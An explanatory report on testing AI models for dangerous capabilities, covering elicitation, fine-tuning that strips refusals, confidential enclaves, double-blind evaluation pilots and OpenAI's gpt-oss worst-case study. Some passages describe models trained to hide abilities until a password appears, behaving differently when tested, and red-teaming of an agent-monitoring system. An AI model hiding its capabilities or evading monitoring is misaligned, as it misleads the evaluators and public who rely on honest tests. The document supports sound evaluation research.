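# Capability elicitation, fine-tuning and agentic testing inside confidential enclaves

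## What a dangerous-capability test needs and what an enclave permits

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Developers run these tests on their own models before release and also invite outsiders to run them, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. When outsiders test a model, the developer does not want anyone to copy it, and the evaluator does not want its test questions to end up in the next model's training data. A confidential enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, the two sides can bring the model and the test together inside one without either handing anything to the other. How well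 this works depends on what the test involves, and a serious dangerous-capability test involves much more than a list of questions.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

When a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the tester learns almost nothing about its knowledge of them. Refusals come from safety training, and a modest amount of further training can often remove them. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can do that training. So evaluators ask for a version of the model that the developer has trained or configured not to refuse harmful requests.

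A low score from a willing model is also hard to interpret. The model may have lacked a tool it needed, reached its text limit halfway through, or had only one attempt. If it can solve a certain hacking exercise one time in twenty, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time. With fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and one success is enough for an attacker who can see which attempt worked.

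Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. Giving the model described above its fifty attempts is a simple example. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with the best elicitation available to a real user or attacker. If a model solves 20% of a set of exercises in a test, and a criminal with better tools could get it to solve 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, states that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test configuration. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers deliberately created such gaps by training models to hide a capability until a password appeared in the prompt, then compared techniques for drawing it out. They were worried about hidden capabilities because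 people have repeatedly found them in real models, sometimes long after release.

Many elicitation techniques don't change the model's weights. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Citing earlier research, the institute compares the possible gains to a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Testers often build these techniques into a scaffold, the program around a model that lets it call tools, keep notes and work through many steps. A simple scaffold runs each command the model writes, shows it the output and asks for the next command. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer or network where mistakes should do no damage. The transcript records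 the whole run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often by hand. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four specialists keep pressing a chatbot after it refuses a hazardous request, then use their own algorithm.

Other techniques change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning the data are worked examples, so a tester might train a model on solved hacking exercises and then measure it on new ones. In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts and a scoring program rewards the good ones, such as those that retrieve a file hidden on a practice server. Either method can update all the model's weights or train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Low-rank adaptation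 (LoRA) does the latter by freezing an original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter adds about 131,000. A tester could keep one adapter for chemistry and another for hacking, and switch between them on the same base model.

### How outsiders test models now

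How much of this an outside evaluator can do depends on what the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts current and possible arrangements by access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds the ability to fine-tune on the evaluator's own data and some view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access provides the activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and the gradients that guide training. From these the paper builds three access levels and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

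| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, versions without refusals, raw reasoning, safety filters switched off | Minimal: system prompt, broad topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, control of sampling, word probabilities, filter responses | Substantial: adds settings used in deployment and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
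| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Comprehensive: adds dataset contents, scaffold design, full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match to the EU code is the researchers' own interpretation, which they expect to change. They report that evaluators get inconsistent and often black-box-only access, information they cannot check, and days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build a scaffold for the specific model or rerun tests that broke, so they rely on public benchmarks and standard prompts, which find the obvious problems. As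 of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) still describes restricted access and very short deadlines, though it relies on earlier papers for both. Most outside testing remains voluntary. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028.

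In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside their companies. Until then, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluations had tested model checkpoints through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers. METR had tried the first embedded assessment in March, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with four partners, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;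 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as much more restrictive than the promise.

OpenAI's pilots are about alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own controls. This work is valuable, but it does not establish the most a model could do for an attacker. Embedding also protects the developer more than the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards such as company-managed devices, logs of evaluators' activity and screening of whatever leaves the building. These protect the developer's secrets but would give the developer a fairly good view of the evaluator's.

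### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formalizes this two-sided problem. P_M is the information that the model owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. If the evaluator's secrets, P_E, also overlap with what the owner needs to know, R_M, the problem is mutual, and the parties cannot solve it by protecting only one of them.

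The model's owner most wants to keep the weights secret, because they are expensive to train and because of what a thief could do with them. The owner also wants to protect the architecture, the training methods and data, the procedures for generating answers, the inference code, and the details of the safeguards. An evaluator can infer some of these indirectly. For example, word probabilities make test results more precise, but an evaluator who collects enough of them can work out the width of the model's internal layers.

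The evaluator wants to hide its prompts, any data it uses for fine-tuning, and its grading methods. If prompts get into training data, later scores mean little, and prompts about weapons or hacking may themselves be dangerous. The case for hiding methods rests on an analogy with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from details such as steering wheel position and behaved differently during it. An AI developer would not need to detect a test this way, since it normally knows when one is taking place. Both the developer and the evaluator have reason to hide transcripts, because a single one can contain the evaluator's questions and the model's unfiltered reasoning.

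The evaluator also needs to know which version of the model it is testing and whether the public will get the same one. It needs a version without refusals and, for stronger methods, some view of the model's internals. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping sensitive material safe. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, but this would reveal the test to the owner.

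An API run by the owner favours the owner, who keeps the weights and can read every prompt. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, had a similar doubt, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private set.

Hiding the test from the owner also prevents the owner from helping to improve it. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more information about the model instead, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of what the developer already knows. This seems right for a fixed set of questions but is less convincing for elicitation,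 where the developer's engineers probably know better than anyone which settings and tools bring out the model's best work.

### How an enclave works

An enclave's protection comes from four steps. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains them while reporting a test that hid a Google model from the evaluators and the evaluators' prompts from Google.

1. Memory encryption. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data, and the key disappears at shutdown.
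2. Measurement. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The resulting chain runs from the firmware up to the application.
3. Attestation. The hardware signs a report of these fingerprints with a key that traces back to secrets burned into the chip at the factory, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check the signature. The person checking supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old one.
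4. Release. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to, and sends its weights or prompts only if they match. Alternatively, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes, the data can wait in encrypted form while a key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave that passes the check.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia's H100 can form its own enclave, which exchanges encrypted data with the enclave on the main processor. The design principles from Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs cover only inference (running a finished model), not fine-tuning.

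The parties must still trust that the chip's secrets have not leaked and that its manufacturer and the cloud provider will not collude against them. They also rely on the manufacturer's closed-source firmware at the lowest layers. More important in practice, the software inside the enclave must have no way of its own to send data out, because a program with an open remote login would leak everything and still produce a valid attestation.

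Engineers designed enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator does not see the weights and the model owner does not see the test, has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues propose that each party submit its code and that the enclave run nothing until both have approved it. Because the code may itself be secret, they would let a party black out sections if an automatic check confirms that those sections call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Even this took too much engineering in the Google test, so the evaluators accepted some code that nobody on their side could inspect.

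The signed report establishes which agreed program ran, but not whether that program was a good test. A grading script that marks correct answers wrong or a scaffold that cuts off the last line of every instruction will still pass the check. Confirming that the tested weights are the ones later deployed to the public is a separate task, for which Bucknall and colleagues suggest version identifiers that reveal nothing else about the model.

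### A fixed program and an open search

An enclave therefore works best when both sides can agree on the whole computation beforehand, including the weights, the questions, the grading rule and the single score it returns. Elicitation seldom works this way, because testers choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. For example, a tester runs the model on a hacking task and sees from the transcript that it stopped because a tool returned more text than it could process. The tester shortens the tool's output and runs the task again. The model gets further but fails for another reason, which may call for a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning.

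Review can delay each turn of this loop at two points. The tester has to see some of the results, but every transcript or error message is egress, data leaving the enclave, which the owner may want to inspect first. The tester also has to change something, and if the change affects approved code, both sides must review it again. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review, more than computing overhead, are already the main bottleneck for double-blind tests. If each review took one working day, a tester with a week of access could make about five revisions, as many as they might try in an hour through an ordinary API.

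Before the sealed run, the parties can exchange mock assets, which are fabricated stand-ins for the secret model or dataset, and debug their code against them. Testing with a mock model will expose crashes and badly formatted prompts, but it will not show why the real model stops at the fortieth step of a task, which is the kind of failure elicitation is meant to find and fix.

The parties could instead start by approving a more general program that accepts any prompt, training data or tool command the evaluator sends. The evaluator could then search freely without a new review at each step. But the owner's check would confirm only that a general-purpose testing program is running, so the owner would know little about what the evaluator will do with it. The owner would have to protect its secrets by limiting what the program accepts and what it outputs, and a limit tight enough to protect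 the weights may also withhold the transcript the evaluator needs to choose the next experiment.

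## Fixed question sets: the double-blind pilots of 2024 and 2026

All double-blind evaluations so far have used fixed question sets. The evaluator writes the prompts beforehand, the model answers them, and a program or a person grades the answers. Both sides can therefore approve the whole computation before it starts. Evaluators have some reason to fear that their questions will end up in training data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking papers that found 42% of them may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through services that could reuse it for training. The survey counted about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

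### A rehearsal with public data

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute. OpenMined develops PySyft, an open-source Python library that lets researchers run code on another organisation's data without seeing the data. The test used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation with secrets on both sides and then enforce the agreement.

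Each organisation set up a server, which PySyft calls a Datasite, to store its asset and control who could use it. The enclave was a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Both organisations had to change their firewall rules before the three machines could exchange data.

Next, each side uploaded a mock version of its asset in the same format as the real one. A mock question set, for example, could have the same columns as the original but made-up questions about cooking. A researcher from either organisation could use the mocks to write the evaluation in ordinary Python and check that it ran. The researcher then submitted the code with policies stating which assets it would use, under what conditions it could run and who would receive the output.

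The institute and Anthropic reviewed the code and the policies separately, and each could check the enclave's attestation through Nvidia's and Microsoft's verification services. Both had to sign all of the code before anything could run, and they could review every action in the project in a shared log. After both approved, the researcher started the run. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel, the code ran, and only the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and erased the remaining data.

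Agreement and execution took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Trask and colleagues thought ordinary engineering could shorten the machine time, and they were more interested in the other 27 minutes. That is probably close to the minimum for an agreement of this kind, because everyone was on the same call and the assets were public, so nobody had to wait for replies or argue about trade secrets. Participants also said the process showed them a lot of technical detail, and they asked for something simpler, like the padlock browsers show for secure websites. The request is reasonable but a little worrying, since joint approval protects people only if they understand what they are approving.

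Beers and Toner (2025) write in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the same pilot's evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the data were in the enclave. This does not strictly contradict OpenMined's figure of twenty-eight minutes, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile, because OpenMined recorded little more than a minute for loading the assets and running the code. Beers and Toner may have been using a loose upper bound or counting a longer session. OpenMined's figures are the better ones to use because they are more exact and come from the people who ran the pilot.

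The pilot produced no useful information about a model's capabilities. With five questions, a score can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and everyone already knew GPT-2 was harmless. The pilot also exposed two things that a real test would have to hide: Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner point out, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

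### Approving code that the reviewer cannot read

Joint approval is simple when both sides can read the program. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. The program prints the name of the richer one, deletes the numbers and stops. Because only the balances are secret, both millionaires can fully check the program before they send anything in.

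In a model evaluation, the inference code and the grading code may be secret too. A party that refuses to show its code is asking the other side to approve a program that might leak the other side's secrets.

Trask and colleagues, in their 2026 report on the Google test, get around this by breaking the code down into functions, then smaller functions, and eventually basic operations such as adding two arrays of numbers. Those operations come from open-source libraries like PyTorch and JAX and reveal nothing secret. The developer's secret is which operations the model uses and in what order. An automatic tool, syft-restrict, therefore only has to confirm that every hidden line keeps to the allow-list. The list can include array addition, but not functions that open a network connection or write to a place from which another program might send the data out.

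This check covers only where data can go, not whether the hidden code runs the model faithfully. For example, a developer could hide a few lines of permitted arithmetic that make the model refuse more often, and syft-restrict would not flag them. To rule this out, the evaluator would need evidence that the same code serves the public.

Hiding the evaluator's code is harder because the evaluator usually receives the result. Even without a network connection, the code could steal some of the model's weights by copying them into the output. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allow-list must also exclude functions that could leak the owner's intellectual property, but they do not specify which ones. For a question set, an easier solution is to put the model behind an interface that accepts and returns text, so that the evaluation code never handles the weights.

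### The Gemini runs

The first double-blind test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. It used a small model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the model had been generally available since July 2025, and Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

Two evaluators tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts for drawing out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that the aim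 was to keep test questions from reaching a model before its test, and that this would matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and those by government bodies.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark with 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories (MLCommons, 2026). Half are public practice prompts and half are private (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). MLCommons also keeps reserve sets to replace prompts as they become less useful for testing, and AVERI used a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

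AILuminate covers topics similar to those of a dangerous-capability test, but it grades how safely a model responds to hazardous prompts, so a refusal is generally a good answer. The pilot therefore tested how Gemini behaves, and a perfect score would not have shown what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

The procedure had changed a little since 2024. The side that launches the enclave also pays for it, and its only privilege in return is that it can switch the enclave off. Mock assets had become optional. If the model accepts prompts through a standard interface, its owner can just name the interface, and the evaluator can write code for it. The enclave in this case was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Google sent the weights into it and ran the model on its own serving software, which exchanged data with other programs in the machine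 over a local channel.

In the general design that Trask and colleagues set out, the evaluator receives only aggregate metrics from the enclave. AVERI, however, could decrypt both the prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff graded the outputs themselves. Google saw neither the prompts nor the outputs, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This was a sensible compromise for this model. Anyone can get text from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through Google's API, so Google gave up little by letting AVERI read some more. AVERI's graders could tell a refusal from an answer that had broken off halfway, which they could not have done from a single score.

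The same compromise would be harder to reach for an unreleased model that does not refuse requests. Its replies to prompts about biological weapons might contain working instructions, and the evaluator would take them away without the developer having read them. The developer might therefore want to inspect the replies first, which would reveal much about the questions.

The partners published the method but no scores, so the public can't tell how Gemini did. They also didn't publish a comparison of the model's answers in the enclave and through Google's ordinary API, which would have shown whether the enclave changed them. MINT Research says AVERI gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and took no payment for the work.

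### How much AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge where the Google test fell short of their design. One shortfall was that AVERI accepted proprietary code without inspecting it. To avoid this, Google would have had to run Gemini using only layers found in open-source libraries. Without a guarantee from the allow-list, AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software to keep the prompts from leaking.

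A second shortfall was that AVERI could not independently confirm that the operating system inside the enclave matched its public source code. The fingerprint in an attestation is only useful to someone who knows what software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can compile the source, get exactly the same file and compare fingerprints, so that one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. Google publishes the source of its guest system and the fingerprints to expect, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build also uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the file exactly. AVERI could therefore confirm only that the enclave was running a build that Google had published.

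In the pilot, Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, although the design calls for each participant to do its own checking without a central service. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the guest system. This is awkward because an enclave's users have to trust the cloud provider not to collude against them, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google.

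An independent cloud provider would separate these roles, as Azure did in 2024, but a developer with its own data centres may not want its weights on a rival's machines. An outside verifier seems easier to arrange. After the first pilot, Trask and colleagues noted that anyone can run an attestation service, although the parties have to trust whoever runs it.

Even with these gaps, the arrangement was better than a promise not to keep logs. With an ordinary API, one wrong setting can put the evaluator's prompts in a training set. To read AVERI's prompts, Google would probably have had to deliberately tamper with its own software or falsify an attestation. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-logging rules had long kept test prompts confidential. If they are right, the enclave's main benefit is that an evaluator no longer has to take this confidentiality entirely on trust.

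The pilot also needed only one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to move to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections between them. The team behind the 2024 pilot had already warned that, in larger clusters, the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal details of the model even if every message is encrypted.

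### Publishing a score that users can check

In both pilots the results went to the organisations involved. Members of the public would need another way to check whether the chatbot they use has passed a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for this purpose, built at the University of Cambridge.

In their system, an auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the questions, neither of which the developer sees. The developer sends its encrypted model M to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox and releases one aggregated result, R. It then signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, a user can send a prompt p to the model in another enclave and receive an answer x with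 a second signed statement, which ties p and x to M and R. The user can then confirm that the answer came from the model that got that score, but only if the developer also serves its users from enclaves.

The developer is protected by the small size of the output, rather than by reviewing the auditor's code as with PySyft. If R is a whole number from 0 to 500, one run can reveal at most nine bits, far too little to steal a model. The auditor can therefore keep its methods entirely secret, and nobody has to compile an allow-list. The drawback is that nobody reads the model's answers.

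For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To save memory, they quantized the model, storing its weights at about 4 bits each instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages that include attempts to get around safeguards). They repeated the tests on two ordinary processors without an enclave, and with the 16-bit model on a GPU.

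| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or a piece of one. At the speeds measured, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Each token cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on four ordinary cores, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine at twice the hourly price. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues state a ratio of 21.7, but by their own figures that is the ratio between the four cores without an enclave and the GPU.

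Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU. Rajore and colleagues had already run Llama-2-7B, a model of nearly the same size, on an H100 in confidential mode. Each sample took 0.05354 seconds, about 1% longer than the 0.05298 seconds it took without protection. The slowdown for BERT-Base, a much smaller model, was closer to 18%. These timings are averages over only ten samples, but are roughly in line with Nvidia's estimate of less than 5%, which the reports on both OpenMined pilots repeat.

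Rajore and colleagues also tried secure multi-party computation, in which two machines compute a joint result by exchanging encrypted data, without either side having to trust special hardware. Each sample took over 12 seconds, about 230 times as long as without protection, and a test of 5,153 samples would have required nearly 200,000 gigabytes of traffic. Enclaves are therefore much more practical for large models.

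For capability testing, the Cambridge prototype's loss of accuracy may matter more than its cost. The model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a shorter limit on text length. In their system, an enclave quantizes a large model and signs a statement that the smaller version came from it. They would then treat an audit of the smaller version as a valid approximation of an audit of the original. But if the smaller version does worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, the original will look safer than it is.

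Formatting problems also accounted for some of the missing accuracy. When Schnabl and colleagues left out replies that the grading program couldn't read, accuracy in the enclave rose to 57.4%, which implies that about one reply in ten was unreadable. A tester with access to the replies would notice this quickly and fix the prompt or the grading program. An auditor who received only R couldn't detect the problem unless the audit code counted the unreadable replies.

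### What the runs left out

Any of these tests could have included some simple elicitation. An evaluator can decide beforehand to ask each question fifty times, or in ten different wordings, and put the loop in the code that both sides approve. The extra attempts would take more computing time but raise few new confidentiality questions.

No human tester conversed with the model in any of the runs. AVERI's staff read the replies afterwards, and MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate does not test sustained interactions. To press the model after a refusal, a tester would have to see its reply and send a new prompt while the enclave was still running. The models also had no tools. They produced text for a grader, and no program ran commands they had written. Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation could help secure tests of more advanced models on capabilities like cybersecurity, but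 this is speculation about future work.

Nobody fine-tuned a model in these enclaves, although GPT-2 and Llama are open models that anyone may train. Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning only as something their preparation step might support later. Fine-tuning would need a different kind of program from the ones in these pilots, because the evaluator's secret data would have to change the weights or train an adapter. A text-only interface, which can shield a model during a question set, does not allow that.

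## Fine-tuning to find the worst case: OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes a full fine-tuning campaign on its own model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI ran the campaign on its own machines, without an enclave. It was about to release the model with open weights, so anyone would be able to download it and train it further. OpenAI would have learned little about what attackers could make of the model by counting its refusals, so it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before the release, and then measured the result.

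OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They studied biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level there and that a little more training would not change this.

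OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, a stronger closed model, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too. For biology, the team also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download.

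### What the training changed

The team mainly used reinforcement learning, on the same in-house system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general ability. For biology, the team trained the model to browse the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, the model worked in a sandbox with a command line on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a hidden string by, for example, breaking into a program or solving a cipher. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

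OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical summary that came with the release, compares some of the results with human experts' scores.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts (0% before training, because it refused) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
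| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | 0%, like every other model tested |

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other internal tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement came from using the browser and no longer refusing requests. The team noticed early on that the model was weakest at finding faults in protocols and built training data for that skill, but the model still fell short of the experts.

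The training achieved little in cybersecurity. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading the output of its tools and dropping promising approaches too early. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts, or having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

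Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again. They fitted this formula to the percentage of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the usual one for repeated attempts. A smaller α allows for a model that tends to fail the same way each time. For example, with α at 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The main evaluations used only 16 attempts per challenge, so the figure of 367 is probably extrapolated from far fewer attempts.

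OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI released it. The fine-tuning result is much better evidence than a low score from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because a well-equipped team had tried to raise the score and mostly failed. It is still a lower bound on the model's capability, because the training sets were fairly small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were simple. The team also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

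As outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft of the method, a description of the training data and results from an earlier trial on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They also questioned the team for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, for example by adding more training data on faulty protocols and a new test built from protocols that were not online.

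METR (2025) reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. METR could not check the last step of the argument because OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

### What prompting misses

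Fine-tuning a model for one dangerous task takes more resources than prompting. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a developer can prompt a single model that doesn't refuse requests and use it to test many capabilities. Fine-tuning is worth the extra resources only if it finds abilities that prompting doesn't.

To test this, researchers need models with hidden abilities of known size, and few natural examples exist. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Like the models in *The Elicitation Game*, theirs showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise answered like a much weaker model. The researchers used the score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover without it.

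A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a weak model often left performance far below its maximum, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, worked only if the locked model already gave some good answers to reward. In mathematics the model gave very few, and reinforcement learning did much worse.

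Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers added the lock late, by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much. *The Elicitation Game* later found that fine-tuning was the most effective way to unlock models with passwords. Putting worked examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal values as it runs, did not.

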